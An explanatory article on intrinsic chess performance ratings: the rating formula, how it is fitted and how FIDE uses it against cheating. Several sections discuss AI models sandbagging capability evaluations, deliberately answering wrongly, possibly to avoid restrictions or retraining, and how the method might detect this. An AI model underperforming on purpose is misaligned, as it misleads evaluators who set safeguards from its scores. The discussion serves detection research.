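# Chess intrinsic performance ratings applied to AI model outputs, with a reference model in the engine's place

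## Rating a chess player by the quality of the moves

An intrinsic performance rating (IPR) estimates how strongly someone played chess from their moves rather than from who won. A chess program much stronger than any human assigns a value to every legal move in each position. A statistical model then estimates what level of player would typically make the same choices, on the same scale as ordinary chess ratings. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, developed the method with Guy Haworth of the University of Reading. The world chess federation, FIDE, relies on it when a player is suspected of taking moves from a computer. The calculation uses only the values of the options and the player's choice, so it might also rate an AI model by its answers to questions, including a model that answers badly on purpose.

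### Results, engines and decisions

The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The system computes a player's expected score from the gap between the two players' ratings, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. In the common version of the formula, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is 0.5 for equal players and about 0.76 for a player 200 points ahead. After the game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the actual score minus the expected score. Regan and Haworth (2011) point out in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* that the numbers have no absolute meaning, because the formula uses only differences between ratings, though federations work hard to keep the numbers stable over time. By convention, a master is rated about 2200 and a grandmaster about 2500. World champions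 since Bobby Fischer have been rated around 2800.

Rating players by their results works well over hundreds of games but is imprecise over one tournament. In nine games between equal players who draw half the time, the standard deviation of a player's percentage score is about 12 points, or roughly 80 Elo points. Luck alone would therefore put a 2500 player's result for the event below 2420 or above 2580 about a third of the time. The result also depends on how well the opponent plays. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, point out that a player can win a badly played game because the opponent blundered, or defend very well and get only half a point. Arbiters often meet the first case. When a player beats a string of opponents rated 300 or more points higher, people start to suspect cheating, but Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, writes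 that the opponents often turn out to have made more mistakes than usual.

Looking at individual moves avoids much of this, provided that something can tell good moves from bad ones. Chess engines are programs that do this by searching ahead through possible continuations and giving each legal move a numerical value. The value is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +35 means that the player to move will be better off by about a third of a pawn after playing that move. Search depth is the number of ply, or single moves by one side, that the program looks ahead. Engines deepen their search one ply at a time and revise the values at each step, so a move can rank first at depth 9 and third at depth 13. Any comparison between a player and an engine therefore has to fix the depth beforehand. Regan warns of complainants who count a match whenever the engine ranked the player's move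 first at any point in its run, which inflates the total.

Engines can do this job because they have long been stronger than the best human players. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz 10 in December 2006. By 2013, when Regan and Biswas wrote, programs on home computers had reached the 3200s on the Elo scale, while the highest human rating in history was 2872.

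Rating moves instead of results provides much more data. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but Regan and Biswas estimate that those games contain about 1,500 significant move choices, or thirty per game, even after excluding opening moves known from books and positions where one side is winning easily. If observations were independent and equally informative, thirty times the data would cut the sampling error by a factor of about 5.5. The actual reduction is smaller because one move is less informative about a player than a whole game, and consecutive moves often belong to a single plan. Rating moves also keeps the opponent's blunders from counting in the player's favour and gives full credit for a brilliant defence.

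### From the 2006 accusations to FIDE's rules

The method grew out of a scandal. In the autumn of 2006 Kramnik played Veselin Topalov in Elista, Russia, to reunite two rival world championship titles. Kramnik went to the bathroom often during play, and Topalov's camp suspected that a computer was helping him. On 4 October Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, put out a press release, which ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9* (2006) reproduces. It listed the share of Kramnik's moves after the opening that coincided with the first choice of the engine Fritz 9: 63% in the first game, 87% in the second, 78% over five games. (The figures were careless. For game three Danailov counted 46 moves after the opening, in a game where only 28 remained.)

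The match rate is the share of decisions in which a player picks the option with the highest value. A match rate of 87% does look damning beside the usual range. According to Regan, the expected match rate with Stockfish 16, a recent engine, rises only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800.

Regan ran Fritz 9 over the games for many hours and published the logs on his University at Buffalo page, *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* (2006). For game two he got nearly the same figure as Danailov, about 85%. But 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced, so a strong player would have found them without help. On the other 21, the matches looked random. In his run of game three, Topalov matched the engine more often than Kramnik did. His preliminary conclusion was that there was no determinative statistical evidence of cheating, but he added that this did not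 prove that no cheating took place. Wenner (2016) later wrote in *Ken Regan ’81* that Kramnik was "proven innocent", but a test of this kind cannot prove innocence.

Regan drew the method's main principle from the affair and states it in the University at Buffalo's *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*. When one move clearly stands out, strong players will find it anyway, so matching the engine there means much less than matching it on a move it rates only slightly above several others. A raw match rate counts both kinds of match equally.

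In the same year, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko of the University of Ljubljana used an engine to compare how well the world champions had played. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes their criterion as the average deviation between the player's moves and the computer's. They ran the program Crafty over the championship games of fourteen champions and adjusted for style, because calm positional players get fewer chances to blunder. One objection was that Crafty played worse than some of the champions. The reply in ChessBase's *Computers choose* was that small occasional errors cancel out over more than 37,000 positions. This is true of random errors, but if an engine consistently undervalues a certain kind of move, players who favor that kind of move will still be rated too low.

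Regan and Haworth also differed from this study in how many moves they evaluated. Guid and Bratko evaluated only the move played and the move Crafty rated best, at a depth of 12 ply. Suppose that in one position the best move is worth +40 centipawns and the next best −160, while in a second position five moves are worth between +40 and +36 and the rest are far worse. A player who picks the top move in both positions has a deviation of zero each time. Yet almost any competent player would find the best move in the first position, whereas about 20% of players should choose each of the five good moves in the second. The adjustment for style captures some of this difference on average, but capturing it for each decision requires the values of all the alternatives. Regan and Haworth therefore had their engine evaluate every reasonable move, and they fitted two parameters to a player's choices: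 sensitivity, for noticing small differences in value, and consistency, for avoiding large mistakes.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) name Regan's statistical method as the only approved one. It produces a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a player's actual performance and the performance projected from the player's rating. Above a set threshold, the regulations presume cheating, and the player has to rebut that presumption in disciplinary proceedings. A quick screening test can cover every player in a tournament within an hour of the games finishing, while a full test takes hours of computing per game and examines the particular positions a player faced. Regan insists that only the full test supports a judgment. Most often, he says, it finds that a suspicious-looking player had more clear-cut positions than usual, as in Kramnik's second game.

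The method has critics, and some of their criticism is right. Time reported in 2022 that the grandmaster Fabiano Caruana knew of a cheater the method had missed, and that another grandmaster, Evgeny Gleizerov, thought such algorithms caught crude cheats and hid clever ones. Regan conceded that the test is not very sensitive. As a rule of thumb, he could catch someone who cheated three times a game over nine games, but might miss a player who took help only once or twice a game. At that time, FIDE had never punished anyone on statistics alone.

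Twenty years after Elista, Kramnik faced complaints before FIDE's ethics commission for publicly insinuating that other players, among them Hikaru Nakamura and the late Daniel Naroditsky, had cheated online. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises an investigating panel's report that drew on Regan and other experts. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's games in the weekly online event at issue, and the experts objected to Kramnik's use of accuracy figures and performance ratings as proof of misconduct. The commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended. The decision was still open to appeal when ChessBase published *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision in case involving GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026).

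### Playing too well and answering too badly

FIDE also counts sandbagging as cheating, which is deliberately playing below one's ability to lower one's rating and enter a later event with a better chance of winning. But the statistical presumption applies only to players who do too well, with scores above the threshold.

Chess cheats play better than their ratings predict, but the worry with AI models is that they may perform below their ability. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as multiple-choice biology questions or programming problems, and recording how many it gets right. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a score that is too low can leave a dangerous ability without the safeguards it needs. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Someone may have trained or instructed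 the model to do it, or the model may do it on its own because a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining.

In principle, one could detect an AI model that fails on purpose by looking for performances far below expectation instead of far above it. This is harder than catching a chess cheat for two reasons. First, a chess player's rating from earlier games tells the statistician what to expect, but a new AI model has no such record, and its ability is what the evaluation is meant to measure. Second, a cheat who copies from an engine leaves a trace, because computers "play different" from people as well as better, as Regan put it in a 2014 TED Talk that Wenner quotes. A model that fails on purpose doesn't need to copy anything, and it can be wrong in many ways, most of which also occur in models that are merely weak.

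The wrong answers a model chooses may still help show whether it is sandbagging. Genuinely weak chess players err mainly when the options are close in value, and much less when one move is obviously best. A model that missed obvious answers but got fine distinctions right would not fit this pattern. A method that uses the values of all the options could in principle detect the mismatch, which a plain percentage of correct answers could not. Experiments are needed to show whether real sandbagging looks like this.

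Regan considered applications beyond chess early on. Regan and Biswas describe exams and chess games as the same kind of problem, in which someone chooses from a list of options whose true values are known to the examiner but not to the chooser. They hoped the method would one day grade exams, but said they had not yet used it that way. They also note that a test taker, "at least an honest one", does not know the values of the answers. That qualification excludes a sandbagging model, which may know which answer is best and choose another.

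Applying the method to AI models also requires a way to score a model's possible answers as an engine scores the legal moves in a chess position. An ordinary answer key marks one option right and the rest wrong, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from an absurd answer, though a partial-credit scheme would. Many of the tasks that matter most in evaluating advanced models have no key because nobody knows which answer is best. Another AI model could score the candidate answers, but people trust chess engines because of their record of consistently beating human players, and an AI model has no comparable record to support its scores.

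## Turning engine values into move probabilities

Regan and Haworth's model turns an engine's values for a position into a probability for every legal move. It also uses two numbers describing the player, the sensitivity s and the consistency c, because the engine's values rank the moves but don't show how much more often a 1600 player than a 2700 player will pick the third move on the list. The probabilities define a fallible agent, a simulated player who chooses each move at random according to them. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, describes this as rolling a thousand-sided die with each move painted on a number of sides proportional to its probability.

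### The scaled loss

The moves, listed from best to worst, have values v_0, v_1 and so on, in pawns. The raw loss from playing move i is v_0 − v_i. Regan and Haworth don't use this figure directly, because people treat a loss of half a pawn differently when the game is level than when one side is already winning.

*Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, found that players who were 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead made almost double the average error of players in near-level positions. Players behind by the same amount made more than double. It would be strange if strong masters played only half as well once they were half a pawn ahead. The paper concluded instead that people perceive a difference in value relative to the advantage already on the board. Shoppers behave similarly when they cross town to save five dollars on a cheap item but not on an expensive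 one.

The scaled loss δ corrects for this by giving each small slice of lost value less weight the further it lies from equality:

δ_i = ∫ 1/(1 + |z|) dz, taken from v_i up to v_0

A slice lost at equality counts in full, one lost at an advantage or disadvantage of one pawn counts half, and one lost at two pawns counts a third. The integral is the difference between ln(1 + |v_0|) and ln(1 + |v_i|) when v_0 and v_i have the same sign, and the sum of the two logarithms when they have opposite signs. Dropping one pawn from a level position gives a scaled loss of 0.69, compared with 0.41 for dropping from +2 to +1 and 0.29 for dropping from −2 to −3.

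The scaling also brings large blunders closer together. From a level position, a two-pawn blunder measures 1.10 on the new scale and a five-pawn blunder measures 1.79. Regan and Haworth wanted this because either blunder may lose the game, so a strong player should be about equally unlikely to make either. They tried other constants in place of the 1 in the denominator and judged the results by eye, without fine-tuning the curve. They found that constants outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 did worse at levelling the average error.

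A rival explanation for the pattern, which Regan's later work credits to Stedile, is that players rationally take more risks in lopsided positions, and the engine counts those risks as errors. A player's expected score changes fastest when the game is close, so a slip lowers it less once one side is well ahead. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, tried to separate the two explanations using 726,120 positions from tournaments played in 2010–2012. A 150-point rating advantage is worth about a pawn in the evaluations of the engine Stockfish. If players were managing risk, the point of lowest error should have moved by about a pawn when the opponents were unequal. It stayed at zero, which favours the perception explanation, though Regan, Biswas and Zhou call the test partial.

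They also found that the effect was much weaker in games between computers, whose error barely changed as their advantage grew. So the correction reflects how humans play, not a property of the engine values. Anyone rating an AI model would have to check whether its errors need the same correction, a different one or none.

### From losses to probabilities

The next step converts each scaled loss into an exponent. Divide δ_i by s, raise the result to the power c, and take the exponential:

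a_i = exp((δ_i/s)^c)

The best move has a loss of zero, so its exponent is 1. Every inferior move has an exponent above 1. The probability of each move is then the best move's probability raised to that exponent:

p_i = p_0^(a_i), or in full, p_i = p_0^exp((δ_i/s)^c)

A move with a larger loss has a larger exponent and therefore a smaller probability. For example, if the best move has probability 1/2, a move with exponent 2 has probability 1/4 and a move with exponent 3 has probability 1/8.

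The probabilities must add up to 1, and this requirement determines p_0. As p_0 rises from 0 to 1, the sum rises steadily from 0 to the number of legal moves, so exactly one value of p_0 makes the sum equal 1. No simple formula gives that value, but a computer finds it quickly by trial and error.

The resulting formula has an exponential in its exponent, with a further power inside that. Regan calls it a "monstrosity" in his lecture notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), but explains that the middle exponential is necessary. Without it, the exponent would be (δ_i/s)^c, which can be less than 1 for a small loss, making a slightly inferior move more likely than the best one. The exponential ensures that the exponent is at least 1.

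### One position worked through

For example, a level position might offer three moves, with the second about a tenth of a pawn worse than the best and the third about two-thirds of a pawn worse. Their scaled losses are 0, 0.10 and 0.50. Regan and Haworth's agent has s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for a 2700 player, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for a 1600 player. They got both pairs of values by fitting the formula to the moves of real players at those ratings.

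For the 2700 agent, dividing the two losses by s gives 1.25 and 6.25. Raising these to the power 0.513 gives 1.12 and 2.56, and their exponentials are 3.07 and 12.94. So p_0 has to satisfy

p_0 + p_0^3.07 + p_0^12.94 = 1

The solution is p_0 = 0.683, which makes the other two probabilities 0.310 and 0.007. For the 1600 agent, the same steps give exponents of 2.22 and 5.00, and probabilities of 0.600, 0.322 and 0.078.

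The two agents play the second move almost equally often, but the 1600 agent plays the third about once in 13 tries and the 2700 agent about once in 140. The average scaled loss in this position is 0.071 for the weaker agent and 0.035 for the stronger, and nearly all of that gap comes from the third move. The match rates alone, 60% and 68%, would not show this.

Exchanging the parameters one at a time separates their effects. Each row below gives the chance, in percent, that an agent picks each option.

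| Agent | s | c | Best move | Loss 0.10 | Loss 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 level | 0.168 | 0.436 | 60.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| 1600 level with the higher c | 0.168 | 0.513 | 60.5 | 33.9 | 5.6 |
| 1600 level with the lower s | 0.080 | 0.436 | 67.2 | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| 2700 level | 0.080 | 0.513 | 68.3 | 31.0 | 0.7 |

### What s and c mean

The parameter s is a loss on the same scale as δ. When a move's loss equals s, the ratio δ/s is 1 and the exponent is e, about 2.72, for any c. If the best move has probability 1/2, a move that loses exactly s has probability 0.15. In a level position, s corresponds to a loss of about 8 centipawns for the 2700 agent and about 18 for the 1600 agent. A player with a lower s reacts to smaller differences.

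The parameter c controls how fast the exponent changes on either side of that point. Raising c makes losses larger than s count for more and losses smaller than s count for less. Regan describes a higher c as better in general, which holds for large losses, but a higher c also makes small losses slightly more likely. In the table, raising c makes the 1600 agent slightly more likely to play the second move, because a loss of 0.10 is below that agent's s of 0.168.

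Both s and c affect the chance of a blunder, although their names suggest that s covers fine distinctions and c covers blunders. In the table, lowering s alone cuts the chance of the bad move from 7.8% to 2.5%, while raising c alone cuts it only to 5.6%. A fitted c by itself is therefore not a measure of how often someone blunders.

Regan relates the two parameters to chess players' distinction between positional and tactical play. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), he treats s as positional skill, the gradual collection of small advantages, and links c to tactical games full of captures and threats, where most large errors occur. He later compared two world champions who shared first place at Montreal in 1979. Anatoly Karpov, famous for positional play, had s = 0.016 and c = 0.307, while Mikhail Tal, famous for wild attacks, had s = 0.026 and c = 0.365. Karpov's lower s indicates greater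 sensitivity, and Tal's higher c indicates, perhaps surprisingly, greater consistency. The comparison is only suggestive, since the performance ratings from the same games have error margins of 155 and 185 points.

The Montreal values are also far below the 2700 agent's 0.080. Regan analysed the Montreal games with Stockfish 11, whereas the agents in the worked example are based on an older engine, Rybka 3, so the gap does not mean that Karpov was five times as perceptive as a modern 2700 player. Values of s and c can only be compared when they come from the same engine, settings and version of the formula.

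The formula's probabilities can differ widely from what people play in a single position. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) gives an example from a German league game in which White could recapture a pawn in three ways. With parameters fitted to players rated about 2050, the formula gave the three recaptures probabilities of 58%, 14% and 10%. In the 155 recorded games that reached the position, White chose the first recapture 151 times, the second four times and the third never. The position comes from a known opening, so many of those players were probably relying on memory. But a human player can also see a reason to reject the third recapture, which lets Black trade a knight for a valuable bishop. The formula doesn't use such reasons, only the sizes of the losses, so it should be judged on totals over many positions.

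### Three assumptions

The formula rests on three assumptions, which Regan and Biswas set out as axioms. The first, independence, is that the probabilities at each turn depend only on the values at that turn and on s and c, so an agent's choice on move 20 has no bearing on its choice on move 21. A statistician can therefore multiply probabilities across turns to get the likelihood of a whole game, or add them to get an expected number of matches. Real moves often belong to a plan, but Regan argues in *London Calling* that the dependence between turns is sparse because plans are short and players often have to revise them on the next turn. This dependence still makes the calculated margins of error too narrow, so he widens them. Separate exam questions should fit the assumption better than successive moves in one game.

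The second assumption, that two moves with the same value must have the same probability, is false. In *When is a Law “Natural”?* (2012), Regan reports that when Rybka gave two moves the same value, people chose the one it listed first 58% of the time, although they could not see the list. The pattern held even when both moves were bad, and he found no sign that it depended on the player's rating. Rybka re-sorts its moves after each round of search and puts a move above one that was ahead of it only if its new value is strictly higher. The first-listed of two tied moves has therefore often had the higher value in an earlier round, and Regan suspects that whatever gave it that higher value also attracts people.

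He patched the formula by shifting probability towards the first-listed move. After working with other engines, he raised the setting from 0.58 to 0.616 and found that the preference did vary with rating after all. In *Complexity and Choice*, the economists Salant and Spenkuch (2022) reported a related result from a much larger set of games. Across hundreds of millions of moves, experienced players chose complex optimal moves less often than simple ones. Two moves can both be best but differ in how hard they are to find, and a single value for each move can't represent that difference.

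The third assumption, monotonicity, is that raising a move's value never makes a player less likely to choose it. Together with equal treatment, it implies that the best move is always the most likely choice, for beginners and world champions alike. Regan and Biswas doubted this from the start, because chess players commonly believe that weaker players prefer weaker moves. The best move may be a subtle sacrifice whose benefit appears only several moves later, and a beginner may never consider it.

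Regan's data support the assumption even for weak players. His *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examines about 6,000 positions from games between novices rated 1000 to 1200, each with at least ten moves within a quarter of a pawn of the best. If weak players preferred weak moves, it should show in these positions. The novices still played the best move most often, at 17.8%, followed by the second-best at 13.2% and the third-best at 10.0%, and they played the tenth-best only 3.0% of the time.

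But these are averages over thousands of positions, and they can hide positions where the favourite move is a mistake. Regan's revised view is that weaker players are "more likely to be diverted by shiny objects", meaning moves that look good at first but turn out badly on a deeper look. Strong players fall for them too. In the 2008 world championship match, Kramnik captured a pawn, a move also rated well by the engine at moderate search depths, and Viswanathan Anand refuted the idea five moves later. Tamal Biswas, Regan's doctoral student, measured how far the best move's value rises as the engine searches deeper. Players at the 2700 level found the best move 70% of the time when shallow searches already showed its value, but only 30% of the time when it took deeper searches to show it.

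Dropping monotonicity requires the engine's values at several search depths, which let the model account for moves that merely look good. In the positions with many reasonable choices, a version using these values predicted the novices' move correctly 20.0% of the time, up from 17.8%. For elite players rated 2600 to 2800, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 34.6%. Assuming monotonicity therefore reduces accuracy at least as much for the strongest players as for the weakest.

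An earlier attempt at this gain, in 2017, gave practically zero probability to a move that 94 of 911 players had chosen in a well-known position, where the original formula gave it 7.5%. Regan used the original formula from 2011 to 2019. Since then he has subtracted a correction for early appearances from δ and tightly limited the correction's influence. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) still presents the original formula with that one addition. The corrected formula makes an inferior move the most likely choice in about 10 to 20% of positions.

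The monotonicity assumption can fail for an AI model that underperforms on purpose. If the model recognises the best answer and avoids it, its probability of choosing an answer falls as the answer gets better, and no values of s and c can reproduce that.

### Why the ordinary formula fails

Most fields that turn values into probabilities use a simpler formula called softmax. In the present notation it is

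p_i = p_0 × exp(−(δ_i/s)^c), with c = 1 in the ordinary version

In what economists call the multinomial logit model, each option's probability is a multiple of the best option's, whereas Regan and Haworth make it a power of the best option's. Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Gibbs used the same mathematics in nineteenth-century physics. Regan writes in his slides that the model is ubiquitous in AI but doesn't work for chess.

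Softmax sets ln(1/p_i) − ln(1/p_0) equal to (δ_i/s)^c. Regan and Haworth take the logarithm a second time and set ln ln(1/p_i) − ln ln(1/p_0) equal to the same quantity, which is why Regan calls theirs the double-log form.

Softmax and the double-log formula differ in how options affect one another. Under softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two moves stays the same whatever other moves are available, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. When there are many good moves, the double-log formula lowers the probability of inferior ones much more than softmax does. Suppose the position in the worked example gains a fourth option exactly as good as the best. The 2700 agent originally plays the best move 68% of the time and the slightly inferior one 31%, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Starting from those probabilities, softmax would keep the ratio and give the slightly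 inferior move 18%. The double-log formula gives it only 9% and each of the two best moves 46%.

Regan compared the formulas on a tournament held in London in 1883. He analysed its 168 official games with Stockfish 7 and kept 10,289 turns after removing extremely one-sided positions and a few others. The players chose the engine's first move in 47.34% of these turns. He adjusted each formula until it reproduced that figure exactly, then compared its other projections with what the players did.

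Ordinary softmax, with s as its only parameter, failed badly. It projected an average error of 0.145 pawns per turn, but the true figure was 0.270, a gap of 61 standard deviations. It also projected that the players would choose the second-best move 13.8% of the time, but they chose it 16.9% of the time.

Adding c gave softmax a second parameter, so Regan could fit it to the average error as well as the match rate, but the other projections got worse. The projected share of second-best moves fell to 10.9%, 20 standard deviations below the true figure, and the share of third-best moves was 13 standard deviations too low. The formula also projected nearly twice as many tenth-best moves as the players had made. Softmax was giving too much probability to the many poor moves and too little to the good alternatives. Regan tried other fitting methods and loss measures, but none made the projections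 match the actual frequencies.

With the double-log formula, Regan again fitted two figures, the match rate and the average scaled loss. This time, most of the figures he had not fitted were also close to the actual ones. The formula projected that players would choose the second-best move 17.4% of the time and the third-best 9.1%. The actual rates were 16.9% and 9.3%. For every rank from second to ninth, the gap was below 1.6 standard deviations. The projected numbers of small and medium errors were also close. Regan writes that he found the same agreement in every tournament he had analyzed.

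The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the softmax runs used raw losses and the double-log run used scaled ones. Part of the improvement in the London figures may therefore come from the scaling. The checks also overlap, since the shares of all the moves must add up to 100% and an error in one share means errors in others. But a discrepancy of 20 standard deviations on the second-best move is too large for either of these to explain, especially since Regan's attempts to change the loss measure didn't fix the problem with softmax.

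The case for the double-log formula is thus empirical. Regan has no theory of why people's choices should follow it, and he admits that it looks unnatural. Regan and Haworth also tried several other curves for turning a scaled loss into an exponent and got similar results, because the curves nearly coincide for small losses. The important step was making each probability a power of p_0. All this evidence comes from chess, and AI language models use softmax to turn their internal scores into probabilities for the next word, so data on AI models are needed to determine which formula suits their choices among answers.

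The double-log formula consistently projects too many large errors. At London it projected 332 errors of a pawn or more, and the players made 300. It projected 69 errors of four pawns or more, and they made 35, a difference of 4.6 standard deviations. Regan traces this to positions with one completely obvious move. There p_0 should be very close to 1, but a number close to 1 stays fairly large even when raised to a high power, so the formula gives bad moves too much probability.

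When the 2700 agent has only two options in a level position and one of them loses three and a half pawns, the scaled loss is 1.5 and the exponent is about 90. Under the formula, the agent still picks the blunder 3.6% of the time, far more often than a real player of that strength would. This matters less in chess, where most positions offer dozens of moves. Multiple-choice questions usually have four or five options, often with one obvious answer, so the formula could greatly overestimate how often a strong AI model misses easy questions.

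## Fitting the two parameters and converting them to a rating

For each level of play, Regan and Haworth gathered games by players with nearly the same Elo rating and searched for the s and c that made the formula's probabilities agree best with the moves those players chose. To rate someone new, they fit s and c to that person's moves and find the Elo level of players who play equally well.

### The training games

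Regan and Haworth used games in which both players' ratings were within 10 points of a multiple of 100, such as 2700 or 2600. They took every qualifying game from two commercial collections, so they could not favour games that suited the theory. The games came from individual tournaments at standard time controls in 2006–2009, 1991–1994 and 1976–1979. Only the 2006–2009 games reach down to 1600, because FIDE did not rate players below 2200 until shortly before then. For some of the lower-rated sets, they widened the band to 15 or 20 points to find enough games.

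In each game they skipped the first eight turns, which players often know by heart, along with repeated positions and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. That left at least 5,000 turns in each set and just over 25,000 in the largest. The engine Rybka 3 took six to eight hours of processor time for each of the more than 6,000 games.

About 1% of the games were recorded with mistakes. A wrongly recorded move can look like a terrible blunder, and in the master-level sets these mistakes added about 20% to the measured error, so Regan and Haworth corrected them by hand. An AI evaluation would have the same problem if a script misread which answer the model had chosen.

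### What counts as the best fit

The usual way to fit a model like this is maximum likelihood, which picks the s and c that maximize the product of the probabilities the formula gives to the moves actually played. Regan and Haworth tried it, but the fitted agents' match rates and average errors were far from the players' own.

Regan and Biswas give an example of how this can happen. A player faces the same three options twice, and picks the first option once and the third once. The formula has one parameter, z, and gives the options probabilities z, z and 1 − 2z. The likelihood is z(1 − 2z), which is largest at z = 1/4, so the fitted agent picks the first option 25% of the time, although the player picked it 50% of the time. Setting z = 1/2 would correct the match rate, but then the agent would never pick the third option, which the player chose half the time. No value of z reproduces all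 the player's frequencies, so every fitting method leaves some error. If one did, the methods would agree.

Regan and Biswas also object that likelihood uses only the probability of the move played and ignores whether it was the second-best or the tenth-best on the list.

In 2011 Regan and Haworth settled on percentile fitting, which uses the order of the moves. It lays the moves in each position end to end on a line from 0 to 1, best first, and gives each a length equal to its probability. For the 1600 agent in the three-move position worked through earlier, the best move runs from 0 to 0.60, the second from 0.60 to 0.92, and the third from 0.92 to 1. If s and c are right, then over many positions 60% of the chosen moves should lie to the left of the 0.60 point, 30% to the left of 0.30, and so on. A chosen move that straddles the point counts as a fraction. The program compares the expected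 and actual percentages at a grid of points and picks the s and c that give the smallest squared differences.

Percentile fitting made the agents slightly too good. In the 2006–2009 sets, the projected match rate was too high by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points at every level except 2700. Regan and Haworth saw this as an advantage because it makes it harder to accuse an honest player of cheating. In sandbagging detection, the same bias would be a problem because honest subjects would seem to perform below their projected level.

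The remaining method is to choose s and c so that the projected match rate and average error both equal the actual ones, which gives two equations in two unknowns. Regan and Haworth rejected this in 2011 because it projected the frequencies of the second-best and lower moves badly, but by 2013 Regan and Biswas were using it to compute ratings. In *London Calling* Regan explains that match rate and average error are among his main tests for cheating, so he wants unbiased projections of both. He can then check the fit against the statistics he left out of it, as he does with the second-best and third-best moves at London in 1883.

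Regan's current version adds a third parameter. He fits it so that a third statistic is also unbiased, the share of turns on which the player chose any of the moves tied for best (Regan 2026, *Doing Science Faithfully*). The training sets now run from 1000 to 2825 in steps of 25 points.

Fitting this way usually gives the agent the same match rate and average error as the subject, however strangely the subject behaves. If an AI model underperforms on purpose, any sign of an unnatural pattern therefore has to come from the statistics that were not fitted.

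### The table of 2011

The two parameters are hard to estimate separately. A lower s and a higher c both indicate more skill, so a change in one can largely make up for a change in the other. Regan and Haworth found long ridges along which many pairs of values fit almost as well as the best pair. Separating s from c depends on how differently a player treats small and large losses. If every wrong option had the same loss, as under an ordinary answer key, no amount of data could separate them, because s and c enter the formula only through (δ/s)^c, which would have the same value for every wrong option.

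To get a steady progression, Regan and Haworth first fitted both parameters freely and saw that c fell roughly in a straight line as ratings fell. They then fixed c on that line, from 0.513 at 2700 down by 0.007 per hundred points, and fitted s alone. These are some of the results for 2006–2009:

| Elo | s | c | Match rate, projected (%) | Match rate, actual (%) | Average error, projected | Average error, actual |
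|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 0.093 | 0.499 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 0.099 | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0 | 42.9 | 0.133 | 0.137 |

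Between 1600 and 2700 the match rate rises by only 13 percentage points, while the average error falls by more than half. The progression has one irregularity, between 1800 and 1900. It comes from the games rather than the fitting, because the 1800 players did slightly better than the 1900 players on both measures. Regan suspects uneven quality in the games or in their records at the lower levels.

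The fits for the earlier periods are close to these. At 2500, for example, s was 0.093 in 2006–2009, 0.092 in 1991–1994 and 0.091 in 1976–1979. Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had not inflated, contrary to a common belief among chess players. This means that an Elo rating stands for about the same quality of play in 1978 as in 2008.

### One number from two parameters

A new player's s and c will rarely fall exactly on the line in the table. To turn any pair into a rating, Regan and colleagues compute the average error an agent with those values would make on one fixed set of positions, then convert that error to Elo.

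Regan and Biswas first used all the training positions as the fixed set. They switched to a much smaller set of positions from world championship games because it gave the same averages to four decimal places. They call it the "Solitaire Set", after a magazine feature in which readers guess the moves of a master game and score points for each guess.

On this set the agent fitted to 2700 players has an average error of 0.0561, and the one fitted to 2200 players has 0.0917. Regan and Biswas drew a straight line through the six century marks from 2200 to 2700 and got

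IPR = 3475 − 13896 × average error

On the fitted line, an increase of 0.001 in average error lowers the rating by about 14 points, and an agent that never erred would have a rating of 3475. The line is off by 41 points at the 2400 level and by less at the other levels.

The constants are specific to one engine, one fixed set and one way of preparing the data. A year earlier they were 3571 and 15413, and Regan and Biswas got the new ones after improving how they handled repeated positions. The formula is also less reliable below 2200, where the line was fitted without data. With the older constants, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) reports an IPR of 1909 for the games of 2000-rated players and 1561 for those of 1600-rated players.

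### Why everyone needs the same positions

A player's average error depends on the positions as well as the player, so putting it directly into the formula, though simpler, can give misleading ratings. Suppose the 1600 agent gets only easy positions with two options, the second of which has a scaled loss of 0.10. It picks the worse option 36.5% of the time, for an average error of 0.037. The 2700 agent averages 0.035 in the earlier three-move position, which also contains a bad move with a loss of 0.50. The formula would rate both agents near 3000.

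Fitting s and c first avoids this mistake because the fit accounts for the options the player had at each turn, provided that the player's positions offer losses of various sizes. The two agents then face the same positions, and in the three-move position the 1600 agent's average error is about twice the 2700 agent's. Regan's *User Guide for IR Chess Statistical Analyzer* describes the fit as finding the "virtual player" who comes closest to the real one. The program then calculates how that virtual player would do on the fixed set.

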